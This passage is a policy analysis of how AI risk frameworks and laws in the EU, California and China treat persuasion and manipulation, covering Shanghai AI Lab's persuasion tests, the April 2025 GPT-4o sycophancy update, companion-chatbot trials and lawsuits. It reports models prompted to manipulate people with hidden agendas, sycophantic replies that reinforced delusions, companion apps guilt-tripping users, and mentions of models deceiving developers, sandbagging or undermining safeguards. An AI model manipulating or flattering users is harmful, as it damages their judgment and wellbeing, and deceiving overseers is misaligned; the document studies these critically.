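| Risk area | Models past Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line, July 2025 | Google's result for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most | Not near the alert threshold |
| Biology and chemistry | Possibly most; the lab could not rule it out | Alert threshold not reached |
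| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models | Exploratory threshold not reached |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models | No separate threshold |
| Hacking | None | Alert threshold reached |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None | Well below the alert threshold |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not rated | No separate threshold |

In the left-hand column, persuasion clearly seems to reach its threshold before hacking, while in the right-hand column only hacking reaches one. Gemini 3 Pro was newer than any model Shanghai AI Lab tested, which might explain its more serious result on hacking, but not its milder result on persuasion. That difference comes from how Shanghai AI Lab measured persuasion and where it set the threshold.

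### How the lab tested persuasion

The lab recruited 8,913 people, and each discussed three topics with a model. The topics came from a set of nine that included nuclear energy, disposable plastics and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. Participants rated their support from 1 to 10 before and after the discussions. The lab instructed the model to act as a malicious assistant with a hidden agenda and to move each person towards the opposite side.

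Shanghai AI Lab counted a conversation as a success if the rating moved in the intended direction at all. Someone who went from 1 to 2, and still strongly opposed the idea, counted as much as someone who went from 1 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate of the ten models, at 63.1 percent, and Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest, at 41.1 percent.

Ratings also moved the wrong way in 14.6 percent of Claude's conversations and 27.8 percent of Qwen's. People seldom answer the same question identically twice, so some of the successes are probably noise, and the lab reports no control group that would show how many. The design adds to the problem because a person who starts at 1 or 10 can move only in the direction the model is pushing.

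The yellow line is a success rate of 60 percent. With human participants, only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it, and the average across models was 51 percent. By the lab's own threshold, these results do not support its summary, which places most models in the yellow zone "due to their effective influence on humans".

The yellow rating fits only the tests in which models tried to persuade another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. On the same nine topics, eight of ten models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. In a second test, the persuader had to win o4-mini's vote on a ballot measure, and 20 of 23 model versions did so more than 60 percent of the time. The lab assumed that a persuader would win half of those votes anyway, so the 60 percent threshold was only ten points above that assumed rate.

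Models were much easier to persuade than people. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded with 93.7 percent of the simulated voters and 63.1 percent of the real ones. The lab warns that models can't stand in directly for people in this kind of test.

### Whether the yellow lines are comparable

The lines for biology and chemistry have a human benchmark behind them. For chemistry, the lab took the scores of experts on a test of hazardous knowledge, assumed expert-level scores of 80 percent on two other tests, and required a model to refuse at least 80 percent of harmful requests. It turned these into safety points, counting wrong answers and refusals as safe, and averaged them:

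(56.7 + 20 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 5 = 51.3

A model that scores below 51.3 points is in the yellow zone. This threshold represents a model that knows about as much as an expert and refuses most dangerous requests. Its inputs are debatable, and the lab calls it a preliminary reference that needs proper analysis of how harm would happen.

The lab derived the 60 percent line for persuasion from its own results, without testing how often a human canvasser, salesperson or randomly chosen stranger would have moved the same people. A model crosses that line by moving 60 percent of people by at least one point. This is far easier than crossing the chemistry line, which requires roughly matching experts while refusing too little. The lab's ratings therefore can't show that models became dangerous at persuasion before they became dangerous at anything else.

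Google DeepMind's threshold is tied to severe harm, as a catastrophic-risk framework's should be, but nobody outside the company can check it, and a model might do considerable damage without reaching it. Anyone can recalculate Shanghai AI Lab's public threshold, but it is a weak indicator of harm. A better threshold might combine the lab's open scoring with a human benchmark, such as professional canvassers' results on the same topics, and an outcome that costs people money.

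### The 2026 edition

The lab updated its assessment in February 2026. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on persuading other models. Success rates ranged from 82 to 99 percent for reversing an attitude and from 65 to 94 percent for winning a vote, so all ten models passed 60 percent in both tests.

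The researchers conclude in the new edition that recent reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. That may well be true, but they did not repeat the experiment with people, and their 2025 results are the best reason not to assume that people would respond as models do. The risk overview in version 1.5 has no zone ratings, so it is unclear what passing the line now means.

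The models rank differently on the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was joint first at reversing attitudes but seventh at winning votes, while ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 was last at reversing attitudes but first at winning votes. A developer that relied on only one of the tests could easily worry about the wrong model.

Version 1.5 also proposes a safeguard that protects AI models, but not people, from persuasion. The researchers took 9,566 records of human behaviour, added reasoning that showed how people resist persuasion, and trained two Qwen models to resist in similar ways. The smaller model's opinions then shifted 62 percent less than before, and the larger one's 49 percent less, without any loss of general ability. This could help AI agents that negotiate or spend money on someone's behalf.

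Neither framework has worked out how to safeguard people effectively. Google lists general measures for any misuse threshold, such as further safety training, monitoring, closing accounts and verifying users, but none specific to manipulation. Shanghai AI Lab can recommend a controlled release but can't impose one, since it was rating other companies' models. Developers may take up the approach themselves. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for models whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards are harder still for such models, because a developer can't monitor conversations on somebody else's computer, and users don't need an account that the developer could close.

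## Laws that sort models by computing power or scale of harm

Company frameworks base their thresholds on what a model can do. The two main laws on advanced AI, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, start with a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whether they cover a persuasive model therefore depends first on how much computation was used to train it.

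The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (the European Commission's *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or expecting to (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), and must assess and reduce the risks. A lower figure, 10^23 operations, is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose (SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025)).

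California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's main threshold. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which matched ordinary people at persuasion in debates in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would put it above the EU threshold and below California's.

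### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, so a compute threshold can be applied before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. This removes m, the wait for a test to reveal that a model has crossed the line, from the uncovered-period formula. SB 53 directs the state officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets all three criteria reasonably well, though outsiders usually have to estimate it.

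Compute thresholds also spare small companies, which was one of the California legislature's aims. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly described a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency from the largest developers. The bill was narrower than a predecessor the governor vetoed.

### A persuasive model below both thresholds

Computation is a poor guide to persuasiveness. In the British political experiments, the researchers estimated that one post-training update to GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness more than using 100 times as much computation would have. The EU and California computation thresholds differ by only a factor of ten.

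The same experiments included a model that falls below both. Llama 3.1 8B matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is roughly

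6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23.

That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, but training the reward model adds almost nothing to the computation already used to train on 15 trillion tokens. Part of the gain also came from drafting extra replies while the model was in use, and neither threshold counts computation used to answer people.

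The problem is wider than persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI capabilities increasingly improve through post-training and extra computation during use, although larger training runs still help.

Still, the Llama model only matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The models that beat champion debaters came from the largest developers and very probably exceed the EU threshold, so compute thresholds should cover the most persuasive models. These thresholds miss low-compute models that anyone can run on their own computer and that persuade about as well as a leading model did two years ago.

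### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept these points, because a first filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and larger training runs do tend to produce more capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, treats the threshold as one tool alongside benchmarks and decisions about individual models.

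The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is the main safeguard against missing a small model that poses such a risk. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, its training data, and the kinds of input and output it handles. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

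The Commission could presumably use a persuasion test as a benchmark, although persuasion is not one of the listed criteria. It can also consider how many people a model might affect, which may be more useful for judging persuasive models. A moderately persuasive chatbot with 50 million users is a better candidate for designation than a highly capable one with few users.

However, somebody has to notice the small model first. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Good persuasion tests need hundreds or thousands of human participants, so the unit is unlikely to run many on models that nobody has complained about.

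SB 53 has no equivalent route, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the law, whatever it can do. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's computation-based and revenue-based definitions. The legislature acknowledged that smaller models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

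### Fifty deaths in a single incident

SB 53 filters by harm as well as by computation. The safety framework that it requires from large developers has to address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A frontier model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

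- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The table applies this definition to four invented cases.

| Invented case | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over six months, chatbots persuade 2 million people not to vote | No | Doubtful | No |
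| Chatbots talk people out of a vaccine, and 200 die over a winter | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A model acting alone cheats 150,000 people out of $10,000 each | Yes, $1.5 billion | Doubtful | Yes, theft by false pretence |
| A gang closely supervises a model that carries out the same fraud | Yes, $1.5 billion | Doubtful | No |

The voting campaign falls outside the definition because losing a vote is neither an injury nor a loss of property. The vaccine campaign kills enough people, but spreading medical falsehoods is not on the list. A slow influence campaign would therefore almost certainly not qualify, even if it did enormous damage.

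Fraud comes closest to being covered by SB 53. The law covers intangible property, which presumably includes money in a bank account, but it does not define "single incident", so a court might treat the fraud as one incident or as 150,000 separate thefts. The gang's supervision excludes the last case altogether, although the victims lose just as much.

The law requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if their model deceives them to get around controls and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. They don't have to file such a report when a model misleads the public, unless that leads to a harm that meets the definition.

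A legislature can reasonably limit a law on catastrophes to sudden, provable ones. Investigators can count deaths and trace an attack to a particular model, but nobody could establish which of 2 million people stayed at home because of a chatbot. The measured effects of political persuasion are also modest and fade, and fraud is already a crime whoever writes the messages.

The reasoning is less convincing for disclosure rules. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans and results, so a broader definition of catastrophic risk would only have made large developers explain how they assess the risk from persuasive models, without forcing anyone to withhold one. The yearly review may not revisit this choice, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not of catastrophic risk.

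### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the underlying duties in another way.

METR's template shows what compliance involves for manipulation. A developer defines tiers of manipulative ability, with at least one tier above what its models can do now, and describes the safeguards for each. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

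According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must justify their reasoning in a report to the AI Office and keep detailed records for at least ten years.

The Code doesn't depend on the order in which models gain abilities, and it handles updates better than a rule based only on size because developers must assess a model throughout its life, including after further training. METR's template suggests quick tests after each stage of post-training and a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An update like GPT-4o's should therefore prompt new tests even though the model has not grown.

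However, the Code does not set where the tiers begin. A developer can set its manipulation threshold above the level at which harm starts, and the AI Office would have to challenge that choice. By METR's reading, OpenAI's governance framework appears to fall short of the Code because it has no manipulation tiers, while Anthropic's compliance framework at least has them.

### What the EU has enforced

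The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who says the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

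The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

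As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal cases that month, or the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These would be the first cases under the rules for general-purpose models.

All of this known activity concerns hacking, general safety practices or copyright. The questions to developers of systemic-risk models may have included manipulation, but no public account mentions it. The Code's duties on manipulation are therefore enforceable but untested.

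The priority is understandable, since the break-ins had identifiable victims. Even so, Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Regulators would find it even harder to learn that a model was quietly manipulating its users, because there might be no break-in to report.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the Commission's powers extend. The disputed incidents happened during companies' own tests. A case about a chatbot already on sale in Europe would avoid the question of whether the Act covers internal testing, but the Commission would need much better evidence of harm.

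### Bans that ignore the model's size

Another part of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of the model's size or ability. Since February 2025, companies may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique changes what someone decides and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

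These bans would cover a scam whether it was built on Llama 3.1 8B or on the largest model. In the uncovered-period formula, T is the date the ban took effect.

But a ban on techniques does not limit how persuasive a model can be. In Google's policy experiments, Gemini was about equally effective whether the researchers told it to manipulate people or not to deceive them. A company could avoid every forbidden technique and still offer a very persuasive model, which is legitimate if the persuasion is fair. The harm requirement leaves another gap. A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books may deceive its customers, but buying a slightly worse novel is hardly a significant harm, even if millions of people do it.

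The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only biometric data, so it apparently wouldn't apply to an employer who used a language model to look for anger in staff emails, though data protection law might still prohibit this.

Outside workplaces and schools, businesses may use emotion recognition if they tell people about it. Since 2 August 2026, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements has had to display a clear notice. The EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes emotion recognition, until December 2027 for standalone systems.

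Enforcement is uneven too. The AI Office has some responsibility for the bans, but national regulators must supervise many of the businesses that use AI. 高 reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has focused on services that people might treat as companions. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. Consultation on the draft closed in January 2026, and the final rules may differ.

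The draft would forbid emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions. It would also bar providers from making dependence a design goal. They would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when they find extreme distress or addiction, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

A provider would also need a security assessment once its service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This threshold measures audience size rather than computation. It suits persuasion better than a threshold of 10^25 operations, because the harm from persuasion depends heavily on how many people a model talks to. It would miss a small service with a few thousand very dependent users, though the bans would still apply to that service.

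The bans would be the hardest part to enforce. A regulator can check whether a reminder appeared after two hours, but has no simple way to tell comfort from emotional manipulation. The duty to assess users' emotions could also help a provider exploit them, since it would learn which users are lonely or desperate and therefore most vulnerable. The Chinese draft would make emotion recognition a safeguard, whereas the EU restricts it.

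## Companion chatbots and the GPT-4o update: harm that no threshold covered

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them far too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. No threshold in the company's framework applied to this behaviour. The episode also drew attention to how some users gradually become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, even one that its developer never sold as a companion. China's draft rules on human-like AI address this problem directly.

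### Training a model to please

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. In post-training, OpenAI rewards the model's replies according to several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

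Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10 percent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If approval counts for 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and the model's behaviour changes without any change in its abilities.

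People tend to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

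This helps explain why OpenAI's checks failed. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that trial relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Results on the usual tests of mathematics, coding and chat looked good too. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

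The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but nobody appears to have measured how many of them the update harmed.

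### Outside every category

The Preparedness Framework in force that week was ten days old and tracked only technical dangers, such as weapons and hacking. OpenAI tests for these dangers when a model might be at the frontier, but it did not say in its account whether this update qualified. The tests would have missed the problem anyway, because testing what a model knows about pathogens doesn't measure how often it flatters people.

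The persuasion category that OpenAI had just removed would almost certainly have missed the update's sycophancy too. GPT-4o's Medium rating was too low to block a release, and a sycophantic model could look harmless on a persuasion test because it leaves people's views unchanged or strengthens them.

OpenAI had already seen signs of a related risk. Outside testers for its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) examined how the model perceives emotions and the risk of people treating it as human. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT‑4o’s emotional impact* quotes a passage in the card about early users whose language suggested they were forming connections with the model. OpenAI described this risk but did not rate it, because it was not one of the four scored categories.

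### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies these percentages by the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number in 500 million |
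| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose 0.05 percent of users show a sign, and the detector finds them all but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The estimate would be 0.15 percent, and two thirds of the people flagged would be false alarms. Missed cases would lower the estimate.

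The figures show how many vulnerable people a careless update can reach within a few days. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their distress, since any user base this large includes many people who are ill or in crisis.

### What the trials found

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with the MIT Media Lab, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the resulting trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

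People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused heavy use rather than resulted from it. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the season was responsible.

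The random assignment supports firmer conclusions, but the effects were small. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. For the same amount of use, people who typed became slightly more dependent than people who used either voice. But adjusting for time hides any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking, and people talked to the engaging voice for about six minutes a day, compared with about four minutes of typing.

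In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, by altering its internal activity. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in that activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, which includes joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

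At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points, but attachment had grown. When conversations ended, users of the warm versions felt six points sadder on average than users of the cold ones, and this gap widened over the month. They also became keener to have an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of users of the cold versions.

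About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. If the conversations are also about emotional subjects, the number falls to 11. The classification is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, because it rests on trends in each person's ratings over a few weeks. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, and the researchers calculate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

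Other trials are more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, found that people felt no more dependent on AI after friendly chats with it than after keeping a journal.

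A chatbot can also help its users when its developer designs it to. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with access to Flourish, a well-being app, had more positive feelings than a control group, and that their loneliness fell faster.

Surveys and other observational studies conflict on whether companion chatbots help or harm their users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites research on both sides, including a finding that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

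A month of ordinary use therefore seems to do the average person little harm or good. The trials are far too small to rule out rare but severe harm. If 0.15 percent of people show signs of suicidal planning, a trial of 981 people would include one or two of them, and Kirk and colleagues' main trial would include about three.

### The lawsuits

Families of young people who died have sued chatbot companies, and dozens of private suits are pending against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI reports that a California court has grouped several mental-health cases about ChatGPT in a single proceeding. In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue the company, and British Columbia sued in September.

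The largest joint action followed on 14 October, when the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). They also allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

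OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no safer.

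No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused a death. In its account of the April update, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT validated people's doubts and reinforced their negative emotions for a few days. This supports the claim that ChatGPT has at times been dangerously agreeable, but it does not show that OpenAI intended this or that the behavior contributed to any particular tragedy.

These suits rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so the states don't have to show that a model crossed any threshold. Such cases can change a product, but slowly. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, but Meta didn't agree to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram until August 2026.

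### Behaviour or capability?

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the April incident "an AI personality bug". If he is right, one could object that the incident does not belong in a discussion of capability thresholds, because the model gained no dangerous new ability.

The evidence mostly supports this objection. OpenAI solved the immediate problem by restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o that was presumably about as capable. Kirk and colleagues produced different levels of attachment with a single model while barely affecting how coherently it wrote. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics kept people talking longer, and they are crude enough that a fixed script could do much the same.

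A capability threshold low enough to stop the April update would also have stopped the version that replaced it. In the uncovered-period formula, D was the day OpenAI released a badly trained update, and no one could have predicted that date by forecasting capabilities.

Ability still played a part, because people confide in a chatbot that seems to understand them, and fewer would have confided in an equally flattering but less capable one. OpenAI wrote that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and had become much more visible within a year. Models score high on emotional-intelligence tests, which may help explain the change.

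But causing this harm takes only modest ability. Training Llama 3.1 70B took about 6 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of thumb used for the 8B version, which is below even the European Union's compute threshold. The harm also requires no long-horizon or physical competence. Each reply is a short task, and the user keeps the relationship going by coming back every day.

The objection is a weaker reason to leave behaviour out of frameworks altogether, because OpenAI's framework already covers some behaviour. Two of its Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, include a model's propensity as well as its ability. OpenAI therefore monitors whether a model is inclined to mislead its developers, but its framework has no equivalent category for misleading users.

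Scale is a better reason for the omission. The framework's bar is thousands of casualties, and nobody has shown that the April update, which OpenAI removed within days, caused harm close to that level. A very popular chatbot could in principle reach the bar without any single disaster, since grave harm to one in 100,000 of 500 million users would affect 5,000 people.

OpenAI's capability thresholds did not fail in April 2025, but the company had no ordinary release test for a known fault and launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

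### Safeguards since the update

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the new model. The April version was an extreme case of a common fault. That October, Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models disagreed 51 percent of the time.

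In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. The new version was better at recognising distress and encouraging people to seek support from others. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations fell by 65 to 80 percent. It also published results on deliberately difficult test conversations and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

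| Subject | Satisfactory replies, August GPT-5 | Satisfactory replies, October GPT-5 | Clinicians' estimate: fewer bad replies than GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's automated graders produced the two middle columns, and they may be too generous. The graders found that unsatisfactory replies on emotional reliance fell from 50 to 3 percent, a drop of 94 percent. Clinicians found a drop of only 42 percent, even though their baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes as worse than the first GPT-5 in this area. The two groups of conversations may have differed, which could explain part of the gap. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

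Both methods indicate that ChatGPT's responses improved, but neither measures whether users became less dependent or less distressed. That would require following people over time, as the trials did.

Long conversations have been a particular weakness. OpenAI reports that its October models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It has since added summaries that help ChatGPT notice dangers that become clear only over many messages. OpenAI limits the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, so they do not cover someone who is slowly giving up friends for a chatbot.

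Evidence from outside the company is less favourable. In October 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to Fortune. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one.

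## What the cases share, where they differ, and which designs would handle them

Several cases fall outside the four ways a framework can miss an early ability. One is the GPT-4o update, which did harm without crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework appears twice in the table because it treats social engineering and persuasion differently.

| Failure | Case | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
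| Bundled trigger | Anthropic's 2023 policy | A persuasive model stayed at ASL-2 until it gained weapons skills or autonomy |
| Bundled trigger | OpenAI's 2025 framework, on social engineering | Extra safeguards work starts only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Bundled trigger | EU and California compute thresholds | Training computation stands in for ability |
| Missing domain | Anthropic's policy since October 2024 | Separate thresholds, but none for persuading the public |
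| Missing domain | OpenAI's 2025 framework, on persuasion | OpenAI removed the category |
| Missing domain | Google's framework, May 2024 to September 2025 | No manipulation threshold until version 3.0 |
| Missing domain | California's definition of catastrophic risk | Slow influence on the public falls outside it |
| Threshold too high | OpenAI's 2023 framework | Release limits began only at a "country-wide change agent" |
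| Threshold possibly too high | Google's framework since September 2025 | The model must be able to cause severe harm |
| Late measurement | Anthropic's compliance framework, September 2026 | An influence-campaign test gave an inconclusive result |
| None of the four | OpenAI's 2026 governance framework | It lists manipulation but sets no tiers |
| None of the four | Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line | The line is low, and the lab can't impose safeguards |
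| None of the four | The EU's bans and China's draft rules | They depend on techniques or audience size, not ability |
| None of the four | The April 2025 GPT-4o update | The model's behaviour changed, and its abilities probably did not |
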